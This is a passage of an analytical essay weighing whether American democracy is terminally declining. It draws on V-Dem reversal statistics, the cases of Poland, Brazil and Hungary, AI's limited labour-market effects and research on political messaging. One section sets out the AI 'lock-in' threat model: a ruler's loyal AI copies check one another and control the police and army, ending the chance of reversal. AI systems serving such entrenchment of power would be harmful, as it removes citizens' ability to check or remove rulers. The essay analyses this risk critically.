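The oil countries show that rulers who depend on resource income can still choose whether to spend it on their citizens' welfare. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while in Equatorial Guinea they were still above 100. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Omanis became much healthier without gaining control of their government, which is roughly the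 outcome in the last row of the table.

On balance, the research supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse, which is that money rulers don't have to raise from taxpayers can entrench a government that already lacks effective checks. Strong institutions seem to have been Norway's main protection, which makes the recent decline in the U.S. Congress's ability to constrain the president more worrying.

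### Keeping the vote without the leverage

Retired people are a counterexample to the bargaining theory. They can't strike, and they pay little payroll tax. Yet American politicians of both parties are afraid to cut Social Security, the public pension, which takes up more than a fifth of the federal budget. Retired people protect it by voting in large numbers.

A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners are a minority in a society that still depends on its workers, and that those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. So pensioners show that one group can keep its power without economic leverage, but not that people would keep their power if everybody lost that leverage at once.

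Laws can outlast the reasons for passing them. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18, largely because the government was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam and it seemed unjust to deny them a vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly assume in their model of the franchise that an elite can't withdraw the vote. They explain in a footnote that excluding people becomes harder once they can vote and have formed parties.

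But Americans have lost the vote before. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced new restrictions, even though the Fifteenth Amendment forbade denying the vote because of race. This counts against relying on law to protect the vote. It also counts against the bargaining theory, because the Southern economy depended heavily on Black workers. They could not use that dependence to protect their vote because violence and the law prevented them from withholding their work. In terms of the inequality, the loss from a mass refusal to work would have been high, but the chance of it was low.

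The best reply to this argument seems to be that the vote is itself a kind of leverage. A politician needs votes to win an election, whether or not the voters have jobs. The president's party lost Congress in November because people voted against it, without anyone having to strike. Acemoglu (2024), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, distinguishes between formal power, such as the vote, and the de facto power that people have because they can cause unrest. Formal power can mostly suffice as long as leaders obey election results. De facto power becomes essential when a leader tries to ignore a result, because somebody then has to make him leave. AI would do the most harm by removing this de facto power, and the loss might go unnoticed for years if every leader accepted defeat.

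Kulveit and his co-authors would add that elections can continue while deciding less and less. This claim is harder to test, since voters have always had limited influence over what agencies do. One sign would be if winning parties repeatedly failed to change policies run by automated systems, even when they had the legal authority to do so.

### How much work AI has replaced

All this may be a distant problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, but they expect its diffusion to take decades because organizations and laws change slowly. Their prediction depends on separating three stages. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and law firms everywhere adopting the tool (diffusion).

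Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned people who had adopted their view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release that a single release should not change anyone's mind. AI has improved enormously since then, which refutes the prediction that the technology would stall, but testing the prediction about diffusion requires evidence from ordinary workplaces.

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. But a business counts as a user even if it uses AI very little.

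AI's effect on jobs is still small. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical recent month, so AI accounts for roughly 0.3 percent of layoffs. The count leaves out companies that stop hiring instead. In June Goldman put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, which is still little in an economy where employers hire over five million people a month. Construction linked to data centres employs about 319,000 more people than earlier trends would suggest, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

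Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, quotes the political writer Richard Hanania as saying that one has to "try really hard" to see any movement towards Amodei's figure. The article also describes Narayanan's view that people are spending less time on the core task of their jobs and more on checking and supervising AI. The period Amodei's prediction covers runs until 2030, but the evidence so far fits Narayanan's view better.

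Other figures are less reassuring. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The unemployment rate is low, but *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) notes that it fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Real wages also fell, as hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. This is a little surprising because workers usually gain bargaining power when labour is scarce, though fuel prices may explain it better than AI does.

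Goldman's economists think the damage has only been delayed. They expect AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition, mostly in recessions. Routine jobs such as clerical work followed that pattern, declining in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovering.

Even so, 9 percent would hardly change how much the government depends on workers. Suppose taxes on work bring in 75 of every 100 dollars of federal revenue. If 9 percent of those 75 dollars disappeared permanently and weren't replaced, work would still provide about 73 percent of the remaining revenue. For its share to fall to half, revenue from work would have to drop by two thirds, or revenue from everything else would have to triple. Neither is close to happening, and Congress would see the change in its own budget figures before it was complete, so it could act if it wanted to.

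The next recession will be more informative than another year of low layoffs. If employers rehire afterwards, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look much stronger. If they buy AI instead, displaced workers will ask Congress for help. Most federal revenue will still come from people with jobs at that point, and they will be able to use both their votes and their economic leverage to support the displaced workers.

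## Is "deathbed" the right description?

Citizens who still have votes and economic leverage can do a good deal about a political decline, but the word "deathbed" suggests otherwise. Unlike "decline", it implies that the republic is a single patient, that its illness has reached a late stage, and that nobody can prevent its death. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

### One patient or many?

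Parts of the American republic have failed for decades without the rest failing, whereas a body soon dies when a vital organ fails. The political scientist Robert Mickey describes the Southern states of the early twentieth century as "authoritarian enclaves", where one party ruled and most Black citizens could not vote, inside a country that otherwise held competitive elections. Today the weakness is mainly in the federal government, while states and counties ran the midterms competently.

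The Southern enclaves also complicate the question of how old American democracy is. Nord and colleagues calculate that by 2025 it had fallen back to its 1965 level. They say most analysts date real democracy in the United States from that year, when the Voting Rights Act was passed. The republic is nearly 250 years old, but on this view its democracy is only about 60, so old age is unlikely to explain its decline.

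Calling the weakening of checks on power a disease also makes it easier to forget that particular people did it, and that they or their successors could stop. Nobody decides to cause an illness, but a president has to sign each order that weakens a check, and members of Congress have to decide not to object.

### Three earlier alarms

Doctors can recognize the late stage of a disease because they have seen many patients with it. It is harder to tell whether the American republic is in a late stage, because there is only one and people have announced its end before.

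In 1850 John C. Calhoun, the Senate's leading defender of slavery, reportedly predicted that the Union would break up within twelve years, probably over a presidential election. Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election, and seven states left before he took office.

In February 1933, with banks failing, the columnist Walter Lippmann told Franklin Roosevelt that he might have to assume dictatorial powers. Roosevelt did become very powerful, and in 1937 he tried to add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that had struck down his laws. The Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the plan back to committee, although his own party held more than three quarters of the seats.

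In October 1973, Richard Nixon had Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, fired. Cox said it was now up to Congress and the people to decide whether the country would remain under a government of laws. The following July, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes, and he obeyed. He resigned after Republican leaders told him he had too little support to survive a Senate trial.

In 1860 the losers of an election refused to live under the winner. In the 1930s and 1970s, presidents gave way when other branches defeated them, and members of their own party helped defeat them. Trump accepted the loss of Congress, and in that respect the present looks like a false alarm. But it looks worse than the 1930s and 1970s in another respect, because Republicans in Congress did so little to restrain him in 2025.

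Three cases can't establish a rule, and people can also miss a real breakdown of democracy. Around 1900, Southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens, and few white Americans outside the South called it the death of the republic.

### How often do countries recover?

There are many more cases in other countries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) looks at every sustained fall of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral index since 1900. It counts a fall as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years of the fall ending. The 2025 version adds a year of data and puts the share reversed slightly higher. A V-Dem Institute policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg gives separate figures for falls that began in democracies.

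| Which falls | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| All finished falls, 1900–2022 | 48% (98 of 204) |
| Finished falls since the mid-1990s, to 2022 | 70% (32 of 46) |
| All falls, published version, 1900–2023 | 52% (102 of 198) |
| Published version, last 30 years | 73% |
| Began in democracies, reversed after a breakdown, 1900–2023 | 46% |
| Began in democracies, reversed after a breakdown, 1994–2023 | 42% |

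The figures of 70 and 73 percent overstate how often declines are reversed. They count only declines that have ended, so they include those that voters quickly reversed but leave out those that are dragging on. Forty declines were still under way at the end of 2022. If none is ever reversed, the recent rate will be 32 of 86, or 37 percent. The true rate is probably between 37 and 70 percent.

More than half of the 98 reversals also began in countries that were already autocracies. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes again can count as a reversal, but such a case is weak evidence about the United States. For countries that started as democracies, the figures show no clear improvement over time, although the brief warns that many recent cases are unresolved.

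The best support for the deathbed claim is the brief's finding that, since 1994, democracy has broken down in 41 of the 49 such declines whose outcome is known. But that figure covers only declines large enough for V-Dem to count. Kaufman (2025) points to a much larger number of countries that backslide without losing their democracy, and considers the worldwide extent of outright collapse far from catastrophic. A strong judiciary and long experience of democracy make a breakdown less likely, according to Nord and Lindberg, and the United States has more of both than most countries in the sample.

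In January 2025 the brief listed the United States, Brazil and Poland among the few recent democracies that had declined without breaking down. Trump returned to office that month, and V-Dem now dates the start of a new American decline to 2024.

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that this kind of relapse is common. It found that since 1994, nearly 90 percent of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back had failed to hold their recovered level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi had managed it, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

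The percentage is a little uncertain, though not enough to change the conclusion much. The accepted manuscript includes 21 recoveries since 1994 and gives the share that lasted as two, or 10.5 percent, but that percentage is correct only for a total of 19. Five of the 21 were also too recent to judge, and excluding them would make the share two of 16, or 12.5 percent.

The definition of a failed recovery matters more. A recovery fails if the electoral index drops by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the fall V-Dem requires to count a decline. A country could fail this test and still be a democracy. The sample also excludes countries like Poland and Brazil, where democracy never broke down. Brechenmacher cites this research when she warns that a change of party rarely repairs a democracy. But V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy, so the 90 percent figure doesn't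 directly apply to it.

The reasons Bianchi and his colleagues give for relapse do apply. Loyalists of the old government stay in office and obstruct the new one. Leaders who promised reform find that they like the powers they inherited, and Ball expects this of the Democrats.

### Poland, Brazil and Hungary

In Poland, loyalists of the defeated Law and Justice party have obstructed reform. After Donald Tusk's coalition won in 2023, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed reforms, and a Constitutional Tribunal that the party had packed obstructed changes to the state media. In June 2025 another candidate backed by Law and Justice, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for Poland has risen by 0.23 since 2022, so the recovery is real, but opponents can still block many reforms.

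Brazil went further than the United States in holding its former president responsible. After Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, the courts barred him from office and later convicted him of attempting a coup. He began his prison sentence in November 2025. Trump never stood trial for trying to overturn the 2020 result, and voters returned him to office. Brazil's score has risen by 0.16, though the country remains deeply polarized.

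Viktor Orbán lost in Hungary after sixteen years in power, although V-Dem had classified the country as an autocracy since 2018. His loss is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks a long decline must be final. Nord and Lindberg wrote that recovery becomes close to impossible after ten years of decline, with Bolivia as the one possible exception.

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has a majority large enough to change the constitution. In June 2026 his government limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which prevents Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. By the end of November it had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026).

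*How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) argues that Magyar is rebuilding democracy with energy and conviction, despite some stumbles. But Magyar is using tools Orbán built. A retroactive rule that keeps one politician out of office would look alarming in almost any other country, and a later government with an equally large majority could copy the method. V-Dem has not yet published scores for 2026, and the main test will be whether Magyar's opponents can compete fairly at the next election.

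Bianchi et al. rightly point out that following due process leaves the old guard in place for years, while breaking the rules to remove it weakens respect for law. The United States will probably look more like Poland, because Democrats can't override a veto, let alone amend the Constitution. But the difficulty of amending the Constitution also kept Trump from rewriting it as Orbán rewrote Hungary's, so there is less to undo.

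### Does a refounding count as a death?

Ball's belief that the republic has died and returned several times resembles the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's argument that Americans remade their constitutional order three times: at the founding, after the Civil War and during the New Deal. The historian Eric Foner uses the term "second founding" for the amendments that ended slavery and promised equal protection and voting rights.

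The first founding broke existing law. The Articles of Confederation, the country's earlier constitution, required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, but the new Constitution took effect once nine had ratified it. Americans still lived in a republic after the old constitutional order ended.

A republic's constitution can end without ending republican government. In France, the Fourth Republic ended in 1958 and the Fifth replaced it within months, after a referendum. But when the Third Republic ended in 1940, republican government ended with it, because parliament gave full powers to Marshal Pétain, who ruled without elections.

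A refounding is therefore the death of a republic only in the sense that France's Fourth Republic died in 1958, when another democratic republic replaced it. If Ball means that the constitutional settlement of the last ninety years is ending, he could be right, and what follows might be better. But most people who hear "deathbed of the republic" will think of something like 1940, when the authoritarian Vichy regime replaced France's Third Republic.

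### Would the old remedies still work?

Nord and Lindberg find that successful reversals usually depended on a mix of elections, independent courts, broad opposition coalitions and mass protest. South Korea used several of these in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, and 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. The soldiers did not drag them out, although a commander later testified that Yoon had ordered it.

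An automated force might have obeyed, and that possibility is the core of the argument that AI could cause "lock-in", a state of affairs that nobody can later reverse. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the most thorough version in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Dictatorships often end because the ruler dies or his successors want something else. Spain returned to democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, with help from the king Franco had chosen as his successor. AI as capable as people would not age. A ruler could store a detailed account of his aims, run many copies of a system trained to pursue them, and have the copies check one another for changes. If those systems also controlled the police and the army, no successor could help restore democracy as Spain's king did.

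However, the ruler's AI would have to be reliably loyal, and he would have to withstand foreign rivals with AI of their own and stay in power long enough to build all this while he still depended on people. *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* (Levitsky and Way, 2023) attributes the survival of most newer democracies partly to the difficulty of consolidating authoritarian rule. The lock-in argument is that much stronger AI would remove this difficulty, and past experience can't rule that out. But that experience suggests that a would-be dictator would first have to get through a period when his hold on power was insecure.

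AI can also help his opponents. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, and they collect examples of citizens and public bodies doing so:

- Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, had an AI avatar answer thousands of voters' questions. He came fifth out of 56 candidates.
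- The news organization CalMatters uses AI to transcribe California's legislative hearings and to connect legislators' votes with their donors, which gives reporters leads.
- Brazil's courts use AI to work through their enormous backlog, though lawyers there also use it to file more cases.

These are useful, but none of them replaces a soldier who refuses an order. Although a better-informed public can win an election more easily, it still needs somebody to make the loser leave office.

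For the United States, AI may mainly set a deadline for reversing democratic decline. Successful reversals came on average four to six years after a decline began, so for a decline that started in 2024, that would be between 2028 and 2030. Congress is unlikely to have paid for a mostly automated army by January 2029, when Trump's term ends, so the next presidential election should still take place while the army relies mostly on people. A country that let its checks on power stay weak through the 2030s would be taking a much bigger risk than Poland or Hungary did.

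### What alarm does to people

Ball chose his phrase because he thought people were avoiding the subject, and some evidence supports speaking bluntly. Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 ways of reducing antidemocratic attitudes on more than 32,000 Americans. One of the two that most reduced support for undemocratic practices highlighted the threat of democratic collapse with a video of turmoil in countries where it had happened.

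But "deathbed" is stronger than a warning, because it implies that people will probably lose something, not just that they could. Nobody seems to have tested the two messages against each other. The nearest evidence comes from climate research, where Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased information sharing on social media the most, but they reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that funded tree planting. If politics works the same way, a phrase like Ball's may be better at spreading than at motivating people to do dull work, such as staffing a polling station.

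Alarm can also lead people to excuse rule-breaking. In September 2016 the conservative writer Michael Anton compared that year's election to the hijacked Flight 93, whose passengers had to charge the cockpit or die. He argued that if the republic was about to end anyway, conservatives had little to lose by electing Trump, whatever his faults. Democrats could use the same reasoning to justify adding justices to the Supreme Court or ignoring its rulings.

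Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that the Americans most willing to subvert democracy were those who most strongly believed that the other party would do so. People became more committed to democratic norms after the researchers showed them that their opponents valued those norms more than they had thought. A message about decline is therefore safer if it names the officials responsible and does not accuse half the country. Ball blames both parties, hopes for another founding and does not recommend breaking rules, but people who repeat his phrase may leave out these parts of his argument.

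### Rival descriptions

At least three other descriptions are available, and each leads to different expectations.

| Description | What to expect by 2029 | What fits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partisan conflict | Oversight returns with a Democratic Congress, and the next president accepts the old limits | The size of the 2025 fall, and the Justice Department's claim that its independence is a myth |
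| Competitive authoritarianism | The government keeps using the state against opponents, who can still win | The small effect of interference on the midterms |
| Relapsing illness | A partial recovery, with another fall possible under a later president | Little so far, but it is also the vaguest |
| Deathbed | No lasting recovery without new institutions | The president's acceptance of defeat, and recoveries abroad |

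The landslide is weaker evidence against competitive authoritarianism than it seems, because Orbán also lost in a landslide. Better evidence is that the Republicans lost about as many seats as an unpopular president's party normally would.

A relapsing illness seems the best of the four descriptions. American democracy declined in Trump's first term, partly recovered, and then declined much further, and many of the countries that Bianchi and his co-authors studied followed a similar course. Brechenmacher uses a borrowed phrase, "shallow and troubled democracies", to describe a related danger, in which voters keep replacing governments that never fix the underlying problems. A country can last for decades in this condition, so "deathbed" is the wrong word for it, but it would still be a poor outcome for the United States, and a more dangerous one if AI made the next relapse harder to reverse.
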